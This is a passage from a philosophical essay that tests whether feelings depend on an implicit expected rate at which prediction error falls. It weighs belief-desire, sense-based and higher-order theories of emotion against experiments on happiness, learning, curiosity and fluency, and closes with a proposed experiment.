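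The comparators take in beliefs and desires, which are sentences in an inner code that philosophers call a language of thought. Their output is a signal without sentence structure, which varies only in kind and strength, as a sensation of warmth does. The signal draws attention to the new belief and helps update the stores of beliefs and desires. If it is strong enough, the person feels the signal itself or another process that it sets off.

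The signal indicates that one of Mary's desires has come true, but not which one. Reisenzein concludes that her happiness isn't directed at Schroiber's victory, and only seems to be because her attention goes to the victory when the feeling arises.

*Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind* describes emotions as products of mechanisms that monitor a person's beliefs and desires, so emotions are about the person's own mind. This is not a higher-order theory, though, because the signal these mechanisms produce represents a change in the person's beliefs and desires, not the feeling itself.

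The psychologists Castelfranchi and Miceli think that beliefs and desires are ingredients of an emotion. Reisenzein (2012), in *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?*, replies that beliefs and desires only cause it. If he is right, even this belief-based theory grounds the pleasantness of happiness in a sub-personal signal.

The expected rate doesn't fit in this architecture as it stands, because the comparators take sentences as input and produce signals as output, and the expected rate is neither. We could add a comparator that takes two estimates of precision and signals whether error should fall or rise. But its output would be the separate variable for valence that affective inference theory was meant to avoid.

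Reisenzein's theory also needs a second belief to explain why the pianist feels encouraged. Her new belief that she has broken down again frustrates a desire, which should feel bad. To be encouraged, she must also have come to believe, without being certain, that she will soon play the bar cleanly, which would give her hope. She may have this belief without being able to report it, but our only evidence that she does is the feeling itself.

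### Pleasure as a sense

In *Unexpected pleasure* (2008), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder removes belief from the theory altogether, arguing that the capacity for pleasure and displeasure is literally a sense, like sight. This sense perceives the net change in how far a person's desires are satisfied. It also contributes something that bodily sensations alone can't supply. If a burrito and the wind give a woman the bodily feelings that go with sadness, she doesn't feel sad unless she also feels bad.

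A change in desire satisfaction has to be measured from a baseline. Schroeder (2001) says in a note to *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* that he has no precise hypothesis about what sets this baseline, but that it seems to be an average over the not-too-recent, not-too-distant past. Suppose a woman's desires have been satisfied to a level of 10 for months, and a new job raises this to 12. She feels pleasure of strength 2, which fades as the average rises to 12. If she then loses the job and drops back to 10, she feels bad at a level that used to feel neutral.

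The baseline can be implicit and need not be a belief. A circuit that responds less and less to a steady input behaves as if it were subtracting an average, though it may not store one. So an implicit expectation can help determine how good a person feels. But the expectation is of a level, not a rate, and raising it makes any given outcome less pleasant, which is the reverse of the effect in affective inference theory. The pleasure itself is an explicit representation, which Schroeder places in a particular region of the cortex.

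Behme (2005), in a review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), compares pleasure with water to suggest that people could have such a representation without knowing it. Someone who is conscious of water is conscious of H₂O, even if she has never heard of hydrogen. In the same way, someone who feels joy may be conscious of a representation of increased desire satisfaction without being aware of it under that description. Defenders of the expected rate can use this reply too. The pianist's denial that she feels any rate of error reduction doesn't show that she isn't feeling one. But the reply works for water because there is H₂O in front of the person, and for Schroeder because there is a representation in her brain. It doesn't help defenders of the expected rate if the state they need is missing.

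Leonard Katz, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, points out that it doesn't discuss fully expected pleasures or the pleasure of a relaxed mood. Nothing exceeds expectation in either case. Affective inference theory also has trouble explaining the relaxed mood, because a man dozing in the sun has no errors that he expects to fall quickly.

Katz also doubts the neuroscience. Schroeder thinks pleasure gets its content from bursts of dopamine, but these bursts also signal newly predicted rewards, novelty and uncertainty, and about 14% of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unpleasant stimuli. The response to newly predicted rewards could explain the pianist's encouragement, if something in her last attempt newly predicted success. But nothing she wants would have happened yet, so on Schroeder's account her pleasure would misrepresent her situation. Schroeder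 says the same of the pleasures of imagination and memory.

### Fear without conviction, and moods without an object

A visitor to a tower may sincerely say that its glass floor will hold her and still be terrified when she steps onto it. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant because they persist despite the person's beliefs. If fear is the judgement that she is in danger, she must be judging both that she is in danger and that she isn't. People do contradict themselves, but someone who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs normally feels pressure to give one of them up, and the visitor may have nothing left to reconsider. Her fear is more like a visual illusion in which two lines still look unequal after she has measured them and found them equal.

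Reisenzein questions whether people with phobias really believe they are safe. In a 1996 study by Jones, Whitmont and Menzies, people with a spider phobia who were facing a spider thought a bite was much more likely than other people did, and expected it to be more harmful. Many people with the phobia also believe a nearby spider may crawl into their clothes. Successful therapy removes these beliefs along with the fear.

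These findings weaken the standard example, but they don't show that the beliefs produce the fear. A frightened person may overestimate the danger because she is frightened, and a therapy that removed the fear would then remove the beliefs too. Reisenzein grants that the data aren't conclusive. The data also concern phobias, and many people without a phobia feel uneasy on a glass floor.

Recalcitrant fear is easier to explain if the estimate behind it is sub-personal. Schroeder thinks the processing behind pleasure and displeasure is largely encapsulated, meaning closed to other information in the mind. The visitor's knowledge of engineering may therefore not reach the process that frightens her. On affective inference theory, the explanation could be that her visual system forecasts a fall, and with it a steep rise in error, whatever she believes.

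Moods raise a different problem for judgement theories. Someone can feel happy without being happy about anything, and it is hard to say what she has judged. Perhaps she has judged that life is good, but she may deny this. Reisenzein suggests that some moods are temporary dispositions to have emotions rather than emotions. In any case, on his theory no emotional signal represents its object, so a feeling that seems to have no object is less puzzling.

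People can fear something they are convinced is safe, and can have moods without an object. This is good evidence that a feeling doesn't require a matching reflective belief. It doesn't show that a feeling can occur without an explicit representation, because Reisenzein's signal, Schroeder's cortical state and Hesp's valence variable could each occur in someone who denied being in danger. Bonard's newer *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion* also combines beliefs with sub-personal processing, treating appraisals as rapid, low-level operations on pairs of beliefs and desires.

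### Being aware of one's own state

According to higher-order theories, a feeling requires a higher-order thought. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, a state is conscious when the person is aware of being in it, through a further representation with a content like "I am seeing red". This representation usually isn't conscious itself. It becomes conscious only if a third state represents it, which Rosenthal thinks happens when people deliberately attend to their own experience.

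The higher-order theory starts from the plausible thought that we would normally call a state unconscious if the person in it is in no way aware of being in it. Blindsight appears to fit this. Patients with damage to the visual cortex can respond to objects in part of their visual field while denying that they see them, so their brains represent the objects but the patients aren't aware of representing them. LeDoux and Brown (2017) report in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* that frontal and parietal areas become active when a stimulus appears where such a patient can see it, but not when it appears in the blind area.

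On a higher-order theory, an implicit expected rate can't be enough for a feeling, because the system must also represent itself as being in the relevant state. The rate could, however, be what the higher-order state represents. An accountant can write "this shop is making a profit" even though the ledger has no column for profit. Similarly, one state in the pianist's brain could represent that her errors are about to fall, although no other state represents this. She would then be aware of the implicit rate as a fact about herself. But the state that made her aware of it would be explicit, and to be accurate it would need to respond to the estimates that imply the rate.

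### Fear according to LeDoux and Brown

LeDoux and Brown apply a modified version of the theory to emotions. When someone sees a snake at her feet, her brain processes it along two routes. Circuits centred on the amygdala, deep in the brain, make her freeze and raise her heart rate. LeDoux and Brown call these defensive survival circuits and think they operate unconsciously. Meanwhile, her cortex identifies the snake and retrieves what she knows about snakes and herself. A further representation of all this makes her conscious that the snake may harm her. The survival circuits contribute arousal and feedback from the body, so she feels fear and doesn't just know that a snake is near.

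Their evidence is that fear and defensive reactions can each occur without the other. The feelings people report correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily responses. Threatening pictures that people deny seeing can activate the amygdala without any report of fear, and the same happens in blindsight. Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily reactions to threats, yet patients can still feel afraid.

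This is good evidence that activity in the amygdala isn't fear, but weaker evidence that fear requires a representation of oneself. Patients without a working amygdala might feel fear because of some other first-order state. The experiments with unseen pictures also measure what people report, so they can't rule out feelings that people can't report. LeDoux and Brown find the idea of such feelings hard to make sense of and hard to test.

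The expected rate could unconsciously influence the felt state, as survival circuits do in their account, but it could not be the feeling. In their version, an experience doesn't even require a lower-order state of the right kind. They cite rare cases of Charles Bonnet syndrome in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. On their view, what the experience is like depends on the higher-order state, even when the visual cortex can't have contributed much.

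Suppose the pianist's precision estimates imply that her error will rise by 0.4, but a higher-order state represents her as making progress. LeDoux and Brown's theory implies that she feels encouraged, and that she would feel stuck if the higher-order state represented her as stuck, even with the same estimates. The expected rate might normally cause her higher-order state to be accurate, but her feeling wouldn't consist in that rate.

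Higher-order theories also have trouble explaining valence. Representing that my errors will fall is no more obviously pleasant than representing that my train will arrive at noon. LeDoux and Brown say that emotional experiences differ from other experiences in their inputs, such as arousal and bodily feedback. But a roller coaster may produce much the same arousal in someone who loves it and someone who hates it, so their theory still needs to explain which part of the higher-order state makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant.

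### A higher-order state that is not a thought

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has developed a version in which the higher-order state isn't one of the person's thoughts. Activity in a sensory area can come from the world, from imagination or from random noise, and the brain has to tell these apart. Lau proposes that a sub-personal mechanism does this, and that a perceptual experience is conscious when the mechanism classifies the activity as a reliable sign of how things are now. This classification isn't a belief either, since a person can know that she is hallucinating and still see the hallucination.

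Lau's theory is the higher-order theory closest to predictive processing, because judging whether a signal is reliable is much like estimating its precision. The theory is about perception, but if we extended it to feelings, a monitor would check whether a signal of valence was genuine or noise. Affective inference theory already includes estimates of reliability, but if the expected rate is only implicit, there is no signal of valence for the monitor to check.

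LeDoux has also described the higher-order state in less intellectual terms, as a "pre-conscious" redescription that lets a person experience the first-order state. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a 2026 discussion of his book of that name, quotes this view and raises the question of why redescribing one's own mental contents should amount to consciousness rather than just more cognition. The same question applies to Lau's monitor and to any explicit variable for valence.

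### Infants and other animals

Newborn babies cry, and rats avoid places where they have been hurt. Both seem to have feelings, but neither probably thinks about its own mental states. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, critics often object that higher-order theories implausibly deny consciousness to many animals, perhaps all. Some defenders of these theories have accepted that consequence.

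This objection applies especially to LeDoux and Brown because they think emotions involve the self. They argue that an event produces no emotion in you unless it affects you or someone you identify with. In LeDoux's later theory, as *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* describes it, every emotion is a form of self-awareness that depends on episodic memory, the memory of one's own past. A baby who can't yet form such memories would then have no emotions, even when she cries.

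*The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary on the origins of subjectivity, replies that LeDoux and Brown go too far. It cites decades of work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who found that emotional circuits are fundamentally similar in all mammals. It supports the view that an animal needs only an implicit sense of self to approach or avoid things, and that the tone of an emotion is set before any cognitive appraisal. Schlicht and Venter (2019) draw a similar distinction for predictive processing, arguing that people always represent themselves implicitly as the subject of what they perceive, even when they don't perceive themselves as objects.

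Such a minimal self might satisfy a weakened version of LeDoux and Brown's condition. Even that version may be too strong, because some people who have taken psychedelics report losing all awareness of themselves. If any of those experiences were blissful or terrifying, they were feelings without a represented self. However, these reports rely on memory, which may be unreliable.

LeDoux and Brown can answer that similar circuits produce similar behaviour, and that behaviour isn't feeling. The amygdala findings support them up to a point, since a human brain can react to a threat while the person reports no fear. They can also classify the smiles and tears that Merker observed in children with hydranencephaly as behaviour rather than feeling, although those children couldn't have reported a feeling even if they had one. LeDoux (2015) was more cautious, writing that the distinction between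 threat detection and feelings was meant to let researchers study threat detection without settling questions about feelings, and never to deny that animals have them.

Feelings in babies who can't yet speak are less of a problem for the belief theories than they may seem. Reisenzein and Junge (2011), in *Language and Emotion from the Perspective of the Computational Belief-Desire Theory*, claim that human emotions require a language of thought, but this isn't a natural language, and a baby might have one before she can speak. Schroeder's sense requires only desires and a way of registering how well they are being satisfied.

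The examples of animals and infants also do little to show that the implicit rate can ground feelings. If a rat has feelings, they don't depend on reflective thought. But a rat's brain can contain comparators, signals and explicit variables, so its feelings may still depend on those.

### Having a feeling and knowing that one has it

Some of the appeal of higher-order theories comes from treating having a feeling and knowing about it as the same thing. Predictive processing offers a way to separate them. Hohwy suggests that, alongside its predictions about the world, the brain keeps a second set about its own experiences, which he compares to double bookkeeping. When someone switches on a lamp, her brain may correctly predict how bright the light will be but not how dazzling it will look. It then has to correct its model of her experience rather than its model of the lamp.

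The same idea can cover beliefs and desires. The second set of predictions would be about future predictions in the first set, and the brain could test the second set by comparing the action it expected to take with the one it took.

An experiment by Reynolds and Bronstein (2003) shows how the two sets of predictions might disagree. Participants walked 20 times from a fixed platform onto a moving sled, and soon learned to walk faster and lean forward. The experimenters then told them the sled would stay still. The participants said they understood and believed this, yet they still stepped onto the sled as if it were moving. Most were surprised and amused by their own movements. One explanation is that the first set still represented the sled as moving, while the second represented them as predicting that it would stay still. If so, they were sincere but wrong about what they expected.

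The pianist could be wrong in the same way. She can't say what she expects of bar 12, but this shows only that her second set of predictions contains nothing about it. She might even tell her friend she has given up on the bar, and not discover that she was hopeful until she found herself trying it again.

This picture seems to favour the view that a feeling doesn't need a higher-order state. In Hohwy's account, the lamp's dazzle corrects the second set of predictions, so it can't be one of them. If feelings work like this, she feels encouraged before she represents that feeling, if she represents it at all.

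Rosenthal could accept all of this. On his theory, a state is conscious because the person has an unnoticed awareness of it, and knowing about the state through deliberate introspection takes a further step. So someone who fails to recognise a feeling she has doesn't refute him, because she may have the unnoticed awareness and lack only the introspective knowledge. To refute him, we would need a feeling with no higher-order representation, and it is hard to see how anyone could report one.

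With double bookkeeping, a person's rating of how good she feels depends on the second set of predictions, which may be wrong for a long time. Someone convinced that she always practises badly may explain away every sign that she is enjoying herself and give low ratings to sessions that felt good.

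## What do experiments show about expectations, progress and feelings?

Researchers mostly have to rely on people's ratings of their own feelings, which can be wrong, to find out whether feelings follow actual progress, expected progress or the difference between the two. Most experiments measure only one or two of these quantities. Other experiments test whether unnoticed cues can change how familiar something seems or how confident people are, which bears on whether a person could feel an estimate she can't report.

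### Satisfaction and the speed of change

Social scientists already knew that satisfaction with an outcome, such as a salary, depends on its level and on how far that level is from a reference level. Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, proposed that satisfaction also depends on how fast the outcome changes. If so, a worker whose pay rises by 10,000 in one year should be more satisfied than one who takes five years to get the same rise.

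In *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, a questionnaire study with Peter Salovey, they found that speed affected satisfaction more when the questionnaire described an outcome as a change, when the activity was enjoyable in itself rather than a means to something else, and when people controlled the outcome. *Moving Beyond Discrepancies* (2009) reports two studies of people pursuing goals. How fast the gap to the goal changed predicted their reactions even after accounting for the size of the gap, as Carver and Scheier's theory implies.

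These studies separate the effect of speed from the effect of level, but they don't separate the effects of actual and expected speed. If a student's score has risen by 10 points a week for a month, she will probably expect another 10 points next week. To separate the two, researchers could tell half the students that the rise is about to stop. If those students immediately became less satisfied even though their scores had risen just as fast, their satisfaction would depend on what they expected.

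How fast an outcome changes also differs from how fast prediction error falls. A score that rises by exactly 10 points every week is easy to predict, so it produces little error. The studies support error dynamics theory only if distance from a goal counts as an error. Predictive processing allows this, but the studies didn't test it.

### Happiness and unexpected money

In two experiments, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues found that unexpected wins and losses had more emotional impact than expected ones (*Decision Affect Theory*, 1997). People also enjoyed an outcome less if they had missed a better one.

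In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) studied how such reactions add up. They scanned the brains of 26 people who made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, participants rated their current happiness on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. Participants' earnings grew during the session, but their average happiness did not. It was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

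The model that best explained the ratings has a baseline and adds something for each past trial:

contribution of a trial = w₁ × certain reward + w₂ × expected value + w₃ × reward prediction error

The expected value is the average payout of a gamble, and the reward prediction error is the actual payout minus this average. If a participant takes the certain reward, these two terms are zero. Each contribution fades with time. For the average participant, a pound received five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound just received.

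All three weights were positive, and the weight on the prediction error was larger than the weight on the expected value. Suppose w₂ is 4 points per pound and w₃ is 6. A woman who expects £1 from a gamble and wins £2 gains 4 + 6 = 10 points of happiness. If she had expected nothing, the same £2 would have given her 12 points. Expecting £1 adds 4 points but takes away 6, because it reduces the prediction error from £2 to £1.

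In another experiment with 21 people, the program showed the result of a gamble only about half the time. Higher expected values made participants happier even when they didn't learn whether they had won. The basic results also held for 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. Rutledge and colleagues divided these players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry on *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, which lists the original results as mostly confirmed.

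This is strong evidence that expectations affect happiness, but none of the three terms is a rate at which prediction error falls. *Subjective functions* (2025), a theoretical paper, interprets the experiment as support for the idea that people value prediction errors themselves. That can be true only of good surprises. Someone who expects £3 and gets nothing has as large an error as someone who expects nothing and gets £3, but the first person will be less happy. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that a reward prediction error has a sign, which shows whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, whereas in studies of perception people tend to feel better when they predict successfully.

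If affective inference theory applies to the gambling task, the error the brain expects to reduce can't just be the error in predicting the result. When the program hid the result, participants had no reason to expect that error to fall, yet they were happier if the gamble had a higher expected value. Even when they were going to see the result, the expected fall in error would depend on how far apart the two possible results were. A gamble between winning £1 and winning £3 has the same spread as one between losing £1 and losing £3, but few people would be equally happy waiting for the result of either.

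Affective inference theory fits the results better if the brain treats the outcomes it prefers as predictions, as active inference assumes. Winning money then reduces an error, the expected value corresponds to the expected rate of error reduction, and the reward prediction error corresponds to the difference between the actual and expected rates. On this reading, both the expected rate and the difference affect happiness, and the difference affects it more. The theory then explains why people were happier when they expected more and never saw the result, but not why people who had expected more were less happy with the same win.

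A defender could draw on *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, which proposes that mood depends on the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes and represents whether circumstances are getting better or worse. A surprising win could therefore make the brain expect further improvement, and happiness could follow that expectation. In the gambling task, one win didn't make another more likely, but the brain may be used to situations in which luck comes in runs. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants after each result what they expected next.

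*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) applies a similar model to writing. The model calculates how much more positive or negative each of a participant's messages was than expected, and uses these differences to predict the participant's happiness. Researchers fitted it to data from people who had talked to a chatbot, and its predictions correlated at 0.47 with average happiness among people who had kept a journal instead. This shows that the model generalises, but it is weak evidence about causes, since people may write more cheerfully than expected because they already feel happier.

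### Happiness while learning

In most experiments, a larger reward is also a larger surprise and a better reason to change behaviour. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated rewards from learning. They asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. Participants had to learn which car was more likely to win, but before every race they saw each car's prize, which was set at random. In the stable task, the better car won 80% of the time. In the volatile task, the cars swapped their chances of winning every 20 races.

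Suppose a participant thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning. If it wins, her probability prediction error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. Her reward prediction error is 50 − 40 = 10 points if the prize is 50 points, but 10 − 8 = 2 points if the prize is 10. Only the probability prediction error helps her learn which car to choose.

The table gives the average share of the variation in people's happiness that each model explained:

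| What the model uses | Stable task | Volatile task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction errors | 38% | 39% |
| Probability prediction errors | 50% | 44% |
| Probability prediction errors and estimated probabilities | 58% | 62% |
| Wins and losses only | 57% | 63% |

Happiness followed the probability prediction errors more closely than the reward prediction errors, although participants took the prizes into account when they chose a car. Adding the estimated probability also improved the model. But a model that used only wins and losses did about as well as the best alternative. After a correction for the number of parameters, it was slightly worse in the stable task and slightly better in the volatile one. The evidence that expectations mattered is therefore weaker here than in the gambling study.

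The paper's title also suggests more than the results show. If a participant thinks her car has an even chance of winning, a win and a loss produce errors of the same size, and she learns the same amount from each. If happiness depended on how much people learned, that win and loss would feel equally good. But in the stable task, happiness averaged about 64 after wins and 35 after losses. People's happiness followed the kind of error they learned from rather than their progress in learning.

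The study gives us a reason to distinguish valence from the learning rate. The average learning rate was 0.16 in the stable task and 0.47 in the volatile one, but happiness was slightly less sensitive to probability prediction errors in the volatile task. People whose happiness reacted more strongly to those errors didn't learn faster, either. These results don't fit well with Joffily and Coricelli's proposal that valence regulates the learning rate, though valence might still do so in ways that a single average learning rate doesn't capture.

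Blain and Rutledge didn't calculate an expected rate at which errors would fall. Their learning model doesn't imply one either, because it uses one learning rate per task and doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. Researchers could reanalyse the data with a filter that estimates drift and noise, and check whether its forecasts predict happiness better than wins and losses do.

People with more depressive symptoms were less happy in the volatile task (a correlation of −0.23), but not in the stable one. Affective inference theory could explain this if these people overestimated how often the cars changed and so expected their errors to rise. But someone who overestimates change should also learn faster, and symptoms had no clear relationship with the learning rate in the volatile task.

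### Curiosity, suspense and a sense of control

Information can also reduce error, so curiosity might be a feeling of how much error people expect to lose. Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, showed 81 people 69 trivia questions. For each question, participants could say they knew the answer, skip the question, or wait 10 to 30 seconds to see the answer. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how curious they had been about each question and how satisfied they were with the answer.

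Each extra point of curiosity multiplied the odds of waiting by about five. For the 66 people who returned about a week later, Marvin and Shohamy calculated an "information prediction error", which is satisfaction minus curiosity. For example, a curiosity rating of 4 and a satisfaction rating of 6 gave an error of +2. Each one-point increase in this error multiplied the odds of remembering the answer by about 1.2, after taking curiosity into account.

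The experiment separates what people anticipated from how far the answer exceeded it, but it relates the difference to memory, not feeling. Satisfaction was used to calculate that difference, so the study can't show what satisfaction depends on. Participants also rated their curiosity after the trivia task, when they had already seen the answers they waited for. Nobody asked them whether curiosity felt pleasant, like looking forward to a present, or unpleasant, like an itch.

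Suspense is better evidence that feelings can depend on forecasts. Fernández Velasco and Loev describe a 2021 experiment in which Li and colleagues used a task based on blackjack to vary how suspenseful each moment was. The results best fit a model in which suspense is the expectation that the next moment will reveal something important. Error dynamics theory has trouble explaining this, because the errors haven't changed yet. But expecting important news doesn't mean expecting good news. People enjoy suspense at the cinema and hate it in a hospital waiting room, so this kind of forecast doesn't determine whether the feeling is pleasant.

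In *The effect of uncertainty on prediction error in the action perception loop*, Perrykkad and colleagues measured the actual rate at which prediction error fell while participants moved a mouse. Participants had to judge whether they were controlling what they saw, and prediction error had been falling more steeply when they reported that they were. This links the actual rate to a feeling of agency, but agency needn't be pleasant, since a driver who steers into a ditch may be aware that she did it.

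The errors also fell fastest when variability was low or volatility was high. In the greenhouse filter, by contrast, more drift lowers the expected rate. People's errors may have fallen faster in the volatile condition because each change created a new error for them to remove. If so, the actual rate can be high even when a system should expect its errors to keep coming back. Perrykkad and colleagues didn't ask participants how fast they expected to improve or how good they felt. If researchers added those two questions, they could use the same task to measure the actual rate, the expected rate and the difference between them.

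### Feelings from cues that people don't notice

Psychologists once thought that a monitoring mechanism directly detected the state of a person's memory and produced a matching feeling. In the 1990s, most gave up this view because many feelings turned out to depend on indirect cues. For example, people are more likely to feel that they know an answer if the words in the question are familiar.

One cue is fluency, or how easily the brain processes something. In 1998, Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams argued that familiarity arises when processing is more fluent than expected. A woman doesn't feel a sense of familiarity when she sees her husband at breakfast, because she expects to recognise him easily. But a stranger's face may seem familiar if it is surprisingly easy to take in. In Whittlesea and Williams's experiments, participants often mistook invented words such as "hension" for words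 they had seen earlier. These were harder to process than real words, but easier than expected for nonsense. Familiarity therefore seems to depend on the difference between actual and expected fluency, rather than on fluency itself.

Fluency can also affect the face. In a 2009 experiment by Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack, people saw groups of three words. Some groups had a hidden connection, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", which all suggest the sea, while others, such as "dream", "ball" and "book", had none. Connected words increased activity in the muscle used for smiling and reduced it in the muscle used for frowning. Fernández Velasco and Loev treat this as evidence that a feeling of coherence is pleasant. But a facial muscle can react without the person feeling anything, so the experiment can't show on its own that the pleasantness was conscious.

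Signals from the body can have similar effects. Goldinger and Hansen (2005) placed a device under participants' seats during a memory test. On half the trials, just as the test item appeared, the device vibrated too weakly for them to notice. The vibration made them more likely to say they had seen the item before, whether or not they had. In another experiment, people were more likely to say they had seen a face before if it appeared while their heart was contracting, when signals from the heart to the brain are strongest. This happened only when they couldn't recall having seen the face and relied on a feeling of familiarity.

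In a 2016 experiment by Micah Allen and colleagues, participants judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence. Disgust cues that they didn't see caused unexpected arousal, which changed how confident they were. So their confidence depended on their bodies as well as on the dots.

All these experiments suggest that cues people can't report can still influence them. None manipulated how fast participants expected their errors to fall, so the experiments can't separate the expected rate from the actual one. Connecting the cues with rates requires a further theory.

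### A forecast or a rule of thumb?

Fernández Velasco and Loev propose that the brain uses such cues to forecast how its errors will change during a particular mental process. Bodily signals, the properties of the stimulus and the recent course of the errors contribute to this forecast. The forecast gives the feeling its valence, and the feeling then makes some mental actions more likely. Someone who feels she knows the capital of Nepal will keep searching her memory. If she fails for long enough, her brain forecasts slower progress, and the pleasant feeling of knowing may turn into the frustrating sense that the name is on the tip of her tongue.

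Heuristic theories offer a rival explanation, in which cues produce the feeling directly, without a forecast, through rules of thumb such as "if it's easy to process, I've seen it before". A vibration might increase arousal, which the brain mistakes for a sign of familiarity. The feeling about Nepal might fade because a long, unsuccessful search is itself a cue that the name isn't in memory.

Both explanations fit the experiments because both make the feeling depend on the same cues. To choose between them, researchers would have to change the forecast while keeping the cues constant. Suppose a program tells someone trying to remember the capital that its first letter will appear in five seconds. The question is no more familiar than before, and she has recalled nothing new, but she now has reason to expect her error to fall faster. If she immediately enjoys the search more, that would favour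 the forecast explanation. A heuristic theorist could still call the announcement another cue, but would then need a rule that works much like a forecast.

In a demonstration by Fernández Velasco and Loev, readers usually can't make sense of the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped" until they get the hint "parachute". The hint brings a sudden feeling of understanding, which Fernández Velasco and Loev explain by a sharp rise in the expected rate of error reduction. But as with relief at finding lost keys, hardly any error is left to reduce when the reader feels best. They themselves say that the feeling of knowing fades for this reason after someone remembers "Kathmandu".

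They could reply that the brain briefly assumes a sudden improvement will continue, then corrects itself. This would explain the burst of pleasure, but the forecast would match the actual rate for as long as the pleasure lasted, so the example couldn't show whether people feel the forecast or the actual rate.

In a 2008 experiment by Hansen and colleagues, participants judged whether statements were true, and the researchers made some statements easier to read by changing the colour contrast. People were more likely to believe the easy statements, but only when these followed statements that were harder to read. Fernández Velasco and Loev argue that becoming more fluent feels good because it makes the brain expect its predictions to succeed, even if a sudden easy statement might be thought to increase prediction error and so feel bad. That is reasonable, but the improvement was both real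 and unexpected, so the result fits equally well whether feelings follow the actual rate of improvement or the difference between the actual and expected rates. The participants also didn't rate their feelings.

To their credit, Fernández Velasco and Loev say their account would face a substantial challenge if researchers modelled people's expected rates and found that these didn't predict how pleasant or intense metacognitive feelings were. They also predict that these feelings depend more on changes in performance than on its level, but error dynamics theory implies this too, so that prediction is less useful for comparing the theories.

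### Changed behaviour without a reported feeling

An unnoticed cue can also change what people do without changing how they say they feel. In 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger briefly showed people happy or angry faces and masked them so that participants didn't notice the expressions. Thirsty participants then drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but didn't report feeling any better.

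This result calls for caution in interpreting the memory experiments. When a participant calls a word old because of a vibration, the vibration has affected her answer but may not have made the word feel familiar. The heartbeat experiment is less open to this problem, because the effect appeared only when people reported familiarity. Confidence ratings are also closer to feelings than answers of "old" or "new" are, though someone can rate her confidence by reasoning about the task.

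The faces may still have given the thirsty participants a feeling too weak or too brief to affect their ratings. But the experiment makes it more plausible that the brain can evaluate something and act on the evaluation without a conscious feeling.

### Why "not reportable" doesn't mean "not explicitly represented"

Some of these experiments are relevant to unconscious influence but not to implicit estimates. A person may be unable to report a signal because it is too weak, she isn't attending to it, or the circuits that carry it have no connection to speech. In each case, a distinct state in her brain could still stand for the signal.

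The cues in these experiments are probably of this kind. Nerves in the skin respond to the vibration, and the brain receives signals from the heart. The words "salt", "deep" and "foam" may activate a representation of the sea even if the person never thinks of the word "sea". None of the experiments shows that a value can shape a feeling when it merely follows from other estimates.

Brain scans in the gambling study showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, was higher when participants chose gambles with a higher expected value. When they saw the result, the activity was higher for larger rewards and lower if they had expected more. Participants presumably couldn't report this activity, but it varied with the same quantities as their happiness, which makes it a candidate for an explicit signal. It hasn't yet been shown to cause happiness, because Rutledge and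 colleagues found no significant evidence that it linked the events of the task to people's ratings.

Brains can also represent forecasts about the body explicitly. Fernández Velasco and Loev cite a 2020 experiment by Livneh and colleagues on the insula, a region that receives signals from inside the body. When animals got cues for food or water, activity there anticipated their future bodily state, before the body had changed. Because this activity physically carried the forecast, the experiment shows that a forecast can be explicit even when an animal can't report it. It doesn't show that the brain represents the expected fall in error in the same way.

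Conversely, a woman may correctly report that she expects to improve because she works it out when asked. Before then, the expectation may have been only implicit in what her brain represented. So asking people what they expect can't tell us how their brains represent it, whichever answer they give.

### An experiment that could separate them

A suitable experiment would first have to show that a feeling follows the expected rate, and then test whether a separate state carries that rate. Participants could, for example, predict where a dot will appear next on a line. In the greenhouse filter, swapping the values for uncertainty and drift left the learning rate and the next expected error the same, but changed whether the error should then fall or rise.

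The researchers could create high uncertainty and little drift by introducing a slow dot that the participant has hardly seen. To create low uncertainty and much drift, they could use a dot whose position she knows well and add a coloured border that she has learned to associate with large movements. Before the dot appears, they would ask how good she feels. They would pay her only for her next prediction, so that she expects to earn the same in both situations. They would also compare only trials that match in her recent errors and in how far these differed from what she had expected.

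If she felt better with the new dot, her feeling would follow the expected rate, since the actual rate and the difference would be the same in both situations. The researchers could then ask her to bet on whether her errors would shrink. If her bets were no better than chance even though her feelings differed, this would suggest that she felt the effect of an estimate she couldn't report, but it wouldn't show that the estimate was implicit.

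For that, they would have to look for brain activity that varies with the expected fall in error. The activity should be the same for different combinations of uncertainty, drift and noise that imply the same fall. But finding such a pattern with a computer wouldn't be enough, because the computer might be doing the subtraction itself.

The researchers would therefore need to suppress the activity and see what else changed:

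| After suppression | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Her learning stays the same, but her feeling no longer follows the expected fall | A separate, explicit variable links the expected rate to the feeling |
| Her learning and her feeling both change | The activity carries the precision estimates, and the rate could be explicit or implicit |
| Neither changes | The feeling doesn't depend on this activity, though it may depend on a signal elsewhere |

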